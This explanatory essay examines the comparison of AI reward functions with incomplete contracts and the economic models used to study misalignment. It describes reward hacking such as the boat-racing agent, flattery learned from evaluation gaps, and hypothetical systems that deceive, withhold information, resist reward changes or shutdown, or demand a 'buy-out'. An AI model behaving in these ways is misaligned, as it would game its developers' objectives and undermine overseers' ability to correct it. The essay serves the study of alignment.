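# "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment": the argument of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) and what later research made of it

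## The paper and its comparison of reward functions with contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare an AI's reward function with a contract between two people. The reward function is the rule that scores how good each action is in each situation during training. No contract covers every case, but people can still rely on contracts because law and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI alignment (getting AI systems to act on what people actually value) will have no robust solution without similar support from outside the reward function.

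Hadfield-Menell is a computer scientist who was at the University of California, Berkeley, at the time. Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar who held posts at the University of Southern California and then at the University of Toronto. They posted the long version, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), on the preprint server arXiv in April 2018. A six-page version, which they call "a condensed version" in a footnote, followed in January 2019 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in Honolulu. It keeps the argument and the central table but leaves out the boat race and the peas, both described below, and a caveat about strategic behaviour.

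### Reward functions and what they leave out

In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error. The developer writes a reward function, and the training algorithm adjusts the AI towards behaviour that earns a high total reward. Reward misspecification occurs when the reward function differs from what the designer, the user or anyone else affected by the AI's behaviour values. This may happen only in circumstances the designer did not have in mind.

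The long version illustrates this with a boat-racing video game, CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and used it as the reward. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

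Researchers call such behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the scoring rule is flawed from cases where the rule is reasonable but glitches or omissions in the training environment let the agent bypass the challenge. Developers correct the first kind by changing the reward and the second by fixing the environment. The line between the two is fuzzy. The boat race, for example, is mainly a case of a flawed scoring rule, but it would not have happened if the targets did not reappear.

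### Contracts that cannot cover everything

Economists study delegation as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. In an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the principal is a company's main shareholder and the agent is its manager. The shareholder cannot watch everything the manager does, so the manager may act for private gain at the company's expense, a problem economists call moral hazard.

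The ideal remedy would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that states the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance. An agent who cared only about that reward would then do exactly what the principal wanted.

A reward function looks complete because it assigns a value to every combination of situation and action, which makes its gaps harder to see than a contract's. If nobody considered a case, a contract has no term for it, but a reward function still returns a number, often zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and five colleagues, describes how an objective that covers one aspect of the environment may implicitly give no weight to all the others.

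Contracts can look complete too. Suppose a farmer promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The wording requires delivery even if a hurricane wipes out the crop, and payment even if the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the parties probably intended neither.

Longer relationships leave more room for such surprises. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the revised text of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) imagines a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term supply contract. The plant needs pure coal, but coal has many potential impurities, and the parties cannot easily specify in advance what purity means. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. High-ash coal is cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it.

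Most economists accept that real contracts have such gaps, but they disagree about how much the gaps matter. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, complains that the literature has no clear definition of an incomplete contract, and shows that parties can sometimes do without a description of the future. In his example, a researcher tries to produce an innovation worth V to a client, and neither can describe it beforehand. They agree that when the researcher presents a technique, the client will either accept it and pay a fixed share of V, or refuse it and pay nothing. If both can commit never to renegotiate, this contract works as well as one that described the innovation from the start. If they can't, the client can refuse a good technique, pretend it is useless and bargain the price down to V/2.

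So being unable to describe good performance in advance causes harm only when combined with another problem, in this case being unable to rule out later bargaining. This matters for AI too, because a designer who cannot define good behaviour may still recognise it when they see it.

### The parallel reasons, row by row

The comparison centers on a table that pairs reasons for incomplete contracts with reasons for misspecified rewards. The last column below adds the grouping from the paper's text.

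| Why contracts are incomplete | Why rewards are misspecified | Kind of incompleteness |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality: nobody thinks of every contingency | Bounded rationality: negative side effects | Unavoidable |
| Costly thinking and drafting | Costly engineering and design | Unavoidable at a reasonable cost |
| Non-contractibility: nobody can describe the matter, or verify it for an enforcer | Non-implementability: unsolved learning problems | Unavoidable |
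| Planned renegotiation | Planned iteration on rewards | Chosen, because better information will come |
| Planned completion by a third party in a dispute | Planned completion by a third party | Chosen, because better information will come |
| Strategic behaviour | Adversarial blinding, reward preservation | Strategic |

Bounded rationality, the limit on what people can foresee and work out, carries over most directly to reward functions. Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues had already built a small model of it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). A designer, Alice, programs a robot to cross a grid to a target. Her reward function works well on the training grid, which has dirt and grass but no lava. The test grid has lava, and her reward function gives the robot no reason to avoid it. The researchers had the robot treat the reward function as evidence about Alice's aims and plan cautiously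 where that evidence was lacking. The robot then avoided the lava although the reward function still omitted it, even in versions where Alice had built no lava indicator.

A designer may also see a gap and decide that closing it is not worth the effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone that earns its coverage reward by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. This problem is easy to foresee, but fixing it requires someone to decide how much charge is worth how much coverage and then test the result.

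Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that this cost rises steeply as AI systems gain tools. Each tool adds at least one thing to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. With T tools there are at least T + αT(T−1)/2 things to check, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, that minimum is 55 for ten tools and 210 for twenty. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of these things it can cover shrinks towards zero. The calculation assumes that each item needs its own check at some minimum cost, which is too pessimistic if one reviewer can judge the finished work as a whole.

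The row on non-contractibility covers things that cannot be put into an enforceable contract, however carefully it is written. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of research and development: an employer may be unable to specify an invention beforehand, and a court may be unable to verify its quality afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's AI counterpart is any learning problem that no known technique can solve. They also include terms that parties omit because enforcement would cost too much, and match these with engineering limits on the rewards that developers can successfully deploy.

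Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models train a second model, a reward model, on human judgements of answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents the reward model's score as r = αq + (1−α)s, where q is how acceptable the answer is, s is some feature that people's recorded preferences happened to favour, and α, between 0 and 1, is how well the score tracks acceptability. Training can raise r by raising s alone. For example, a language model learns to give long explanations because the reward model associates verbosity with quality.

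The analogy fits well here, with one difference. Courts will probably always have trouble verifying some things, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call certain rewards impossible to implement only "given the state of the art", which changes over time.

In the next two rows, the designer could perhaps write a more complete contract or reward function now but has a reason to wait. The coal mine and the power plant can reopen their contract once they know that ash is the problem. An AI designer likewise chooses between refining the reward function now and revising it after the system has been in use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find this parallel "natural" and connect it with safe exploration, the problem of letting a system try things out without doing harm. In their account, a designer has to weigh the risk of releasing a system when delay would bring better information.

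Developers commonly revise reward functions. Wang and Huang describe developers who discover a hack, patch the reward model and start again, then find new gaming on a dimension nobody was monitoring. In Hart's example, a coal mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. An AI developer's position is easier in this respect, because the developer can ordinarily change a reward function without the system's consent.

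Parties to a contract may also leave a term open because they expect a judge or arbitrator to know more when a dispute arises. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this reason to AI but give no example specific to AI, and for now the parallel is weak. Human raters are perhaps the nearest equivalent. After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that people could evaluate the agent's runs, and thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. But raters usually work for the developer and evaluate the agent during training, whereas a judge is independent of both parties and rules on a particular gap after it has come to light.

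Strategic behaviour fits worst. A party to a contract who knows of a missing contingency may keep quiet about it, because raising it would reveal private information and lead to worse terms. Both parties may also omit something they could easily write down, to control manoeuvring over things they cannot write down. In the long version, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such accounts "do not translate as obviously" to AI, since designers and machines do not bargain over the reward function. The conference version lacks this caveat. The row was also worded differently in the slides of a May 2018 talk, *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, where the entry was "adversarial design".

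Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer two substitutes for bargaining. One is adversarial blinding, a term they take from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which the designer deliberately withholds information from the learner. For example, a classifier trained mostly on simulated objects may do better on real ones if the designer hides from it which data came from the simulation. This is an odd example of a misspecified reward, because the withheld information is about the data.

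Reward preservation is much closer to the case of the contracting party who stays silent. A robot that predicts people will rewrite its reward function might withhold information from them to keep the old one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield expected this only of systems more advanced than those that existed when they wrote.

### Designing under misspecification

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some misalignment is plain error, like a badly drafted contract, but they consider those cases uninteresting. They conclude that other misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Economists who reached the same view of contracts turned to finding the best incomplete contract, and the authors want AI researchers to similarly treat optimal reward design as a central task.

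The boat race only weakly supports this conclusion, since a reward for progress round the course would have been an obvious improvement. Two theorems that Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 support it better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates both, one of them in corrected form. They concern a true reward function and a proxy, which the developer uses in its place. The pair is unhackable if no change in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

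If the available policies include a continuous range (formally, an open set), an unhackable proxy must be equivalent to the true reward function, unless one of the two is trivial, meaning that it ranks all policies equally. If the agent has a finite set of policies, then under a mild condition there is always an unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward function. The qualification "largely" is therefore right. The theorems establish when hacking is possible, but not how often it happens or how much harm it does.

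Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also connect alignment with the two fundamental theorems of welfare economics. According to the first, if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, voluntary trade leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. They regard this as a form of alignment because people trade for their own ends, yet the outcome maximises a measure of social welfare that counts everyone's values. That measure weights each person's values by what they owned at the start, so people who began with little count for little. According to the second theorem, a society that prefers another distribution can reach it through the same markets if it first reallocates what people own. Real markets are neither complete nor perfectly competitive, and most of economics deals with the ways they fall short of these conditions.

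Even a reward function that covered every conceivable situation would fall short in one respect, because it would have to favour some people's values over others'. Drawing on Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nobody can construct a coherent measure of social welfare from individuals' assessments of their own utility alone. Majority voting illustrates the difficulty. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the group has no consistent ranking. Someone has to make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and it will go against some people.

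## The economic models and what they imply for reward design

Economic models of incomplete contracts describe people who pursue their own interests and need a reason to put someone else's first. In the long version of their paper, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the objection that an AI may not fit this description. Its designer chooses its goal, so their goals should match, and nobody has to pay it. They reply that the designer gives the AI a stated reward function, which may differ from the designer's actual goal. Once training on that function has begun, any difference creates a conflict of interest, because the AI can earn high reward at people's expense.

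Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system weakly strategic if its reward function differs from what people value. The boat-racing agent was only weakly strategic, because it had no plan to resist its designers. A strongly strategic system would also resist changes to its reward function or evade shutdown, for example by altering its hardware or manipulating people. In 2018 they considered their lessons for strongly strategic systems speculative, because nobody knew whether or how such systems would develop. Such systems are less remote now. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and are willing to deceive people.

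The reply deals with the AI's interests but not with pay, which matters for several of the models below.

### Selling the firm to the agent

When a contract does not cover a decision, someone still has to make it. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership as the right to make such decisions. For example, if a publisher wants an extra print run that its contract with a printer does not mention, whoever owns the press decides whether to print it.

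In their model, two managers first invest in their relationship in ways that no contract can specify, such as setting up a well-functioning firm. Later they bargain over what to produce and always reach an efficient decision. But the owner gets a better deal, and a manager who expects a poor deal invests less effectively beforehand. Ownership should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more. If that is the agent, the principal should sell the firm to the agent.

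Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat ownership as a way of setting a reward function, since an owner receives the profit. "Selling the firm" to an AI would mean rewarding it for the wider results of the activity it contributes to. They suggest that a social network might reward its photo-tagging system for the size of the network, advertising revenue and success in recruiting employees, and penalise it for bad publicity. Google's tagging system labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. A broader reward might have penalised that mistake even though nobody had anticipated it.

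This may be good advice, but it does not follow from the model. Grossman and Hart separate ownership from methods of payment. In their model, ownership matters because it transfers control over decisions, and a broader reward gives the AI no new control. Broadening the reward is closer to a simpler arrangement in contract theory, in which the agent buys a project for a lump sum and keeps all the returns. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, point out that this solution fails when the principal's benefit is too hard to observe, which is the usual problem with AI. Advertising revenue is easy to observe, but it is only a proxy for what people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that selling Facebook to its news feed algorithms would require a way to give those algorithms the broad values of its users and advertisers, which is again the alignment problem.

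### Under-rewarding what is easy to measure

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, incentive pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work, so a strong incentive for one task can damage another. Their paper begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

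In an illustrative example, an agent chooses effort x on a task that is easy to measure and effort y on one that is hard to measure. Each unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the principal. The agent's cost is (x² + y²)/2 + 0.5xy, where the last term means that effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The agent maximises ax + by minus this cost, where a and b are the rewards per unit of x and y. Because y is hard to measure, b can be at most 0.5.

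The agent increases each effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns:

a = x + 0.5y and b = y + 0.5x

Solving these equations gives:

x = (a − 0.5b)/0.75 and y = (b − 0.5a)/0.75

The net value is x + y minus the agent's cost.

| Rewards | x | y | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| a = 0.75, b = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| a = 1, b = 1 (ideal, but unavailable) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

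Rewarding the measurable task at its true value makes the agent abandon the other task. Reducing a to 0.75 recovers a quarter of the value lost through poor measurement.

To find the best a, consider a small increase in it. For every unit by which x rises, y falls by half a unit. An extra unit of x is worth 1 and costs the agent a, so it adds 1 − a to the net value. In the same way, each unit of y lost takes away 1 − b. The gain and the loss balance when 1 − a = 0.5(1 − b), so the best reward is:

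a = 1 − 0.5(1 − b)

With b = 0.5 this gives 0.75. The reduction helps because at a = 1 the last unit of x costs exactly what it is worth, so the principal loses almost nothing by giving it up. The agent also has too little reason to work on y at that point, since another unit of y is worth 1 and costs only 0.5.

The formula applies only when b is above about 0.42. Below that, the principal does better to give up on y and set a = 1. The result also depends on the two tasks competing. If work on one made the other easier, so that the last term of the cost were −0.5xy, the best a would be 1 + 0.5(1 − b), which is more than the measurable task is worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula has the same property. It also lowers the reward when measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. This consideration has no obvious counterpart in AI, but Holmstrom and Milgrom note that risk aversion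 is not essential to their analysis.

In an extreme case, the best contract has no incentive pay. Home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because customers also need courtesy and attention to detail, which they cannot measure. If the contractor will do some work for a flat fee, and the job is worthless without these qualities, any bonus for speed makes the customer worse off.

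Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the model to self-driving cars. Developers can reward a car for arriving quickly without crashing or speeding, but they have trouble rewarding it for accommodating other drivers. The two aims compete, because a car that lets others merge arrives later. The model therefore implies that weakening the reward for arriving quickly may let an unreliable reward for cooperation have more effect. Developers would need to check in each case whether the aims compete.

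The flat-fee result is harder to apply to AI systems. It assumes an agent that does useful work without incentives, whereas a system that learns only from rewards will learn nothing useful without them. The result fits a language model better, since the model can already write passable answers before its developers train it on rewards. The developers might therefore leave out a reward for some easily measured feature.

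Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. Developers could similarly train a separate system for each kind of task, but only when the tasks can be separated. Driving fast and driving considerately can't be, because the same system has to do both at once.

### What later theorems prove

In the worked example, a poor reward still produces something of value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) asked when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than if they had never used the AI. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot's objective includes only J of these attributes, where J < L, and the robot pursues it as far as it can.

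Their main theorem assumes that a large enough change to the world in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, for any level of welfare, however low, the robot will eventually push welfare below that level if at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. The theorem also includes the converse, that without the assumption there is no such guarantee.

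In their example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. User attention and screen space are limited. Revenue is easy to measure, community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the other two fall in between. When the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective, welfare rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. The broad reward for photo tagging could fail in the same way, since adding more measures does not prevent the decline as long as something important is missing.

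Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. But it is hard to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed. In the second, a person revises the objective at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this can guarantee no more than zero benefit, which the person can get by switching the robot off immediately.

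The guarantee is stronger if the robot wastes no resources, so that it sacrifices one attribute only to gain on another. The person then chooses the attributes that currently add the most welfare for the resources they use, and updates the choice as conditions change. Each step is an improvement if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Combining both remedies leads to the best achievable outcome. These results support planned iteration on rewards, which is listed in the table of parallel reasons.

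The theorem is about unlimited optimisation of a fixed objective. It does not predict how soon the decline begins, and developers can stop training before then.

Wang and Huang, whose calculation about tools appears above, adapt the multitask model to AI systems in general. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to evaluation, and that it has a fixed budget of effort. They represent its behaviour as a mixture, in which a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the principal's real objective. Their main proposition is that such an agent never puts more than the ideal effort into a dimension that the evaluation doesn't cover, and usually puts in less. The principal always ends up worse off than under the ideal allocation.

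In the proof, a dimension has true value w and the evaluation rewards it at r. The agent gives it a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w if not. Dividing by w gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index. Uncovered dimensions always have the lowest index, 1 − λ, so an agent with a fixed budget shifts it away from them. Wang and Huang suggest that developers compute the index before releasing a system. For example, if human raters cannot tell pleasing errors from uncomfortable truths, the index for user satisfaction will be high, and developers can expect the system to flatter users.

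One of their corollaries, that a covered dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1, does not always hold. In one counterexample, two dimensions are equally valuable, only one is covered, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With λ = 0.5, r = 0.9 and w = 1, the covered dimension has an index of 0.95 and the other 0.5. The agent then spends 78 percent of its effort on the covered dimension instead of the ideal 50 percent. An index is therefore informative only when compared with the indexes of the other dimensions.

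Wang and Huang also argue against having one reviewer judge the finished work as a whole, because a single score conveys only one dimension of feedback and leaves the others uncontrolled. But the principal's objective in their own model is also a single number, so a score that matched it would leave nothing to exploit, however many dimensions contributed to it. The difficulty is finding such a score, and the number of dimensions does not show how close a reviewer can come.

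They also conjecture that beyond some level of capability, an agent will put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Greater capability could then make the principal worse off. They give only a partial argument for this.

### Systems that resist correction

Interactive remedies work only if people remain able to intervene. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the principal succeeds, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent succeeds, she approves whatever he recommends, so he has real authority.

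Let E be the probability that the principal becomes informed, and b the agent's benefit from his favourite project. The agent keeps investigating until the cost of further effort reaches (1 − E)b. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.5, this limit falls from 0.8b to 0.5b, because the principal is more likely to overrule him. A busy principal, who is less likely to become informed, loses control but gets more initiative from her agent, and may gain overall.

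Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should weigh the information people need for oversight against its effect on the AI's performance. The trade-off may be real, but Aghion and Tirole's model is a poor guide to how little overseers can safely know, because they generally assume that the agent's favourite project also benefits the principal. That assumption is in doubt when the agent is a strongly strategic AI.

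Their result about communication is more relevant. When a principal can overrule an agent and their interests differ enough, the agent prefers to withhold information that would help the principal investigate. An AI might do the same to preserve its reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect this with the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues. In the game, a robot can act immediately or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to the person, and the person knows which. Acting immediately is worth 0.5 on average. Waiting is worth 1.5, because the person will allow the good action and stop the harmful one. The robot therefore has a reason not to disable the switch. That reason disappears if the robot is certain of its reward function, even if it is mistaken, and weakens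 if the person often misjudges the action. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the game can also represent the robot's incentive to give the person the information to use the switch well.

Costly signalling might help people tell whether an AI is aligned. In a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, employers cannot observe applicants' ability but offer a higher wage to those with enough education. If education is sufficiently more costly for less able applicants, only the more able will get that much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reason that human intervention costs a misaligned AI more than an aligned one, because it changes more of what the AI would otherwise do. Willingness to ask for human input could therefore signal alignment.

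They see a weakness in this proposal. A misaligned AI could ask often about harmless decisions and never about the ones that matter. To notice this, people would need to know which decisions matter, and they may not. An AI might also accept corrections that hinder its goals now to gain more freedom later, and the signal would then no longer separate aligned systems from misaligned ones.

The last of these models concerns renegotiation. A principal may have to pay to change a contract, like the power plant that needs cleaner coal, and the original terms determine the price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1988 paper by Hart to argue that people may have to "buy out" a strongly strategic AI before it accepts a new reward function. Designers should consider this when they choose the initial reward function, because it affects how much people must offer the AI and may give the AI reasons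 to drive that amount up.

The argument holds only if the AI can block the change. Such an AI will judge any offer by its old reward function. If it expects a total reward of 100 from continuing, the offer must be worth at least 100 on the same scale. A developer who has discovered that the old reward function is harmful may be unwilling to offer that much.

### Agents that nobody pays

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who describes AI systems that seek influence until people lose control. Hanson objects that this does not fit the large principal-agent literature on agency failures. Part of that literature is about agency rents, the extra gains that agents can extract when principals cannot monitor them perfectly. Hanson describes an agent as "someone you pay to assist you".

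Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, think AIs will probably work without wages by default. They do not think this changes the models much, since an AI might want some other resource, such as computing power. But this assumes that the AI wants something its principal can give or withhold, which may not be true of a weakly strategic AI. Such an AI's reward is a number that costs the developer nothing, and the AI cannot turn down the job. Models of bargaining and signalling therefore apply much less well to such systems, but the multitask model still applies because it concerns how an agent directs its effort.

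Payment also raises the question of how contracts with AIs would be enforced. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, replies to Hanson that the economic results depend on institutions or rivals that stop agents from abusing their power. Carlier and Davidson agree that most models assume enforceable contracts. They add that people would stop using AIs if contracts with them proved unenforceable, although one commenter doubted that people would notice in time. Another commenter pointed out that no court is needed if the "contract" is the AI's own motivation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use "contract" in this sense, so Armstrong's point applies to their argument mainly where an AI can resist correction.

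Carlier and Davidson consider other problems more serious. Economists rarely study agents who are more capable than their principals. After an extensive search and conversations with contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal's rationality was more limited than the agent's. They did not explain how they searched, so there may be more. They also call the models brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusions. They consider agency rents too narrow a measure of harm, since these leave out what an AI later does with the influence it has gained.

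Most of the models also assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules out the accidents that worry many AI researchers. Carlier and Davidson expect to learn little from models that drop this assumption, because the bad outcome then follows almost directly from the principal's ignorance. Hanson replied in the comments that simple models, such as supply and demand, can still be useful.

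He is right about simple models, and the multitask model is a good example. But it does not help with problems the designer hasn't foreseen. A designer can reduce the reward for x only after noticing that y exists and competes with x. In the lava example, the designer had never considered lava, and no choice of a and b can make up for that.

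## The argument from contract law and how researchers have taken it up

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use contract law to explain how people who hire one another cope with unforeseen problems, which arise often. Their example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room and learns a route while the room has no obstacles. After deployment, a vase of water stands on that route, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function includes nothing about vases.

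Now suppose someone hires a worker on the same terms, with a fixed sum for each box and no mention of vases. When the vase appears, the worker walks round it.

### Why the worker walks round the vase

The worker's contract has express terms, which the parties stated, and implied terms, which are obligations that law or custom reads into the agreement. One of the implied terms discourages her from breaking the vase. If she broke it, the employer might charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she might get a bad reputation or feel guilty or incompetent.

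Legal scholars such as Stewart Macaulay and Ian Macneil developed this view of contracts, called relational contracting. Economists use the phrase more narrowly, for agreements that people keep because they would otherwise lose a valuable relationship or their reputation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield need the broader legal sense because the robot has neither the contract term about the vase nor any reason to obey it.

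Both parties can anticipate the limits of implied terms. The worker can expect a duty to avoid breakage, but no duty to finish the job if her employer locks her out. This predictability makes both more willing to sign a short contract.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, has a similar concept, implied authority. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of an agent who must send a document overnight, to arrive by 10 a.m., for at most $100. Nobody has named a carrier, so the agent may reasonably choose a $95 service over a less reliable one at $75. An agent who spends $150 without authority owes the extra $50. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such liability. The law therefore gives a human agent a standard for filling gaps in instructions and a reason to follow it, and an AI needs some substitute for each.

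To apply the standard, the worker has to predict which actions her community would sanction. In a hard case she or her employer can consult a lawyer or go to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot needs a comparable ability. They conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will require "normative resources external to the reward structure" of the particular application.

Decades of legal scholarship support the claims about contracts. The claim about the worker rests on the example and on research into child development. Very young children spontaneously criticise people who break the arbitrary rules of a game they have only just learned, and between two and three they come to understand that rules can depend on context. The step from people to AI is a conjecture, although the paper's conclusion says that alignment will "inevitably" require such tools. "Conjecture"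 is more accurate, because the example of the worker shows only that this method works for people.

Other methods might save the vase too. Riedl and Desai think that alignment training already makes language models better at inferring what a request leaves out, so a robot controlled by a language model might well walk round the vase. This would not clearly refute the conjecture, because the text the model learned from is full of human norms and is external to any one reward function. But if ordinary training data counts as an external resource, the conjecture requires very little. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, a talk to AI safety researchers, defends a stronger requirement that an AI keep track of the changing norms of the community it works in.

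### Urgent boxes and sacred vases

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield oppose building one community's values into an AI. They consider this as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary so much between communities and situations. They also doubt that a general instruction to minimise impact on the environment would be enough, and they vary the vase example to show why. The worker may have a deadline that she cannot meet without knocking over the vase. The boxes may contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, while nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery.

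A cautious robot, like the one that avoided lava, would do well in the original case but badly when the boxes are urgent. The robot needs a penalty that depends on the circumstances. Damages and exclusion seem hard to apply to an AI, but people also internalise penalties. They feel shame or guilt when they merely imagine others judging them, which Adam Smith described as seeing oneself through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose an AI counterpart in which the system assigns a loss to any action that it predicts a community would judge wrongful in that context.

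They give no formula, but a simple version would be:

score = task reward − 10p

Here p is the predicted probability that the community would judge the action wrongful. Suppose that walking straight ahead earns a task reward of 1 and walking round earns 0.8, because it takes longer. With invented probabilities, the three cases look like this:

| Case | p, straight | p, round | Score, straight | Score, round |
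|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boxes | 0.95 | 0 | −8.5 | 0.8 |
| Urgent medical boxes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5 | −8.2 |
| Urgent boxes, sacred vase | 0.80 | 0.75 | −7.0 | −6.7 |

When the boxes are urgent, the penalty that protected the vase counts against the detour, because people would condemn the delay. A fixed penalty for broken objects could not count against the detour. When the vase is sacred, the scores are so close that lowering the first probability from 0.80 to 0.76 would reverse the choice, and a worker in that position would ask somebody.

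The formula still requires learning p, so it helps only if p is easier to learn than a complete reward function. It may be, because people constantly approve of and criticise one another, and a single ability to predict their judgements would serve many tasks. The experiments in the next section test whether AI agents can learn to make these predictions.

### Norms and preferences

Many alignment methods learn what individuals prefer, for example by asking people which of two answers is better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard learning norms as a separate research programme. A preference is one person's evaluation of two options, whereas a norm is a lasting pattern in a group's behaviour that emerges as its members interact.

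A community's norms can differ from its members' preferences, as an example about tipping shows. Suppose that most diners in a town would rather not tip, but each disapproves of people who don't, because each expects the others to disapprove. A newcomer who relied on a survey of what diners like would conclude that tipping is optional, and other diners would disapprove when the newcomer didn't tip.

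Norms can also explain preferences. The worker may prefer to walk round the vase only because she expects trouble if she breaks it. An AI that learned her preference without the reason would not predict that the preference no longer holds when the boxes are urgent.

The separation is less sharp in practice. At Hadfield's talk, a listener suggested that each person carries a model of the shared norms, which developers could extract through human feedback. Hadfield agreed that people have such a model but replied that the norms keep changing, as they did for mask-wearing during the Covid pandemic. This is a good argument against collecting judgements once and relying on them for years, but it does not rule out human feedback, since developers could collect it repeatedly and ask people what their community would accept instead of what they like themselves.

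### Companies and language models

In an early extension, *Learning from Learning Machines*, LaCroix and Bengio (2020) accept the comparison between contracts and reward functions but reverse its direction, asking what machine learning can teach economic policy. They begin by observing that a system maximising something under explicit constraints tends to end up at the edge of what they allow. A robot required to stay at least five centimetres from vases, for example, will pass them at five centimetres. Similarly, if repealing a law would let a company earn more, the company's most profitable legal plan is already at the limit of what that law allows, so a small mistake in drafting the law can lead to real harm.

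LaCroix and Bengio recommend that regulators rely more on broad principles, which people interpret, and less on precise rules. Their evidence is the success of neural networks at tasks such as translation, where handwritten rules had done much worse. A common type of network is equivalent to a set of simple rules, but the number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of layers. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write out morality as a short list. It is weaker evidence about regulation, because a principle that captures what people mean may still be hard to enforce. An optimiser can also go to the edge of an implicit limit by doing whatever it predicts people will barely tolerate.

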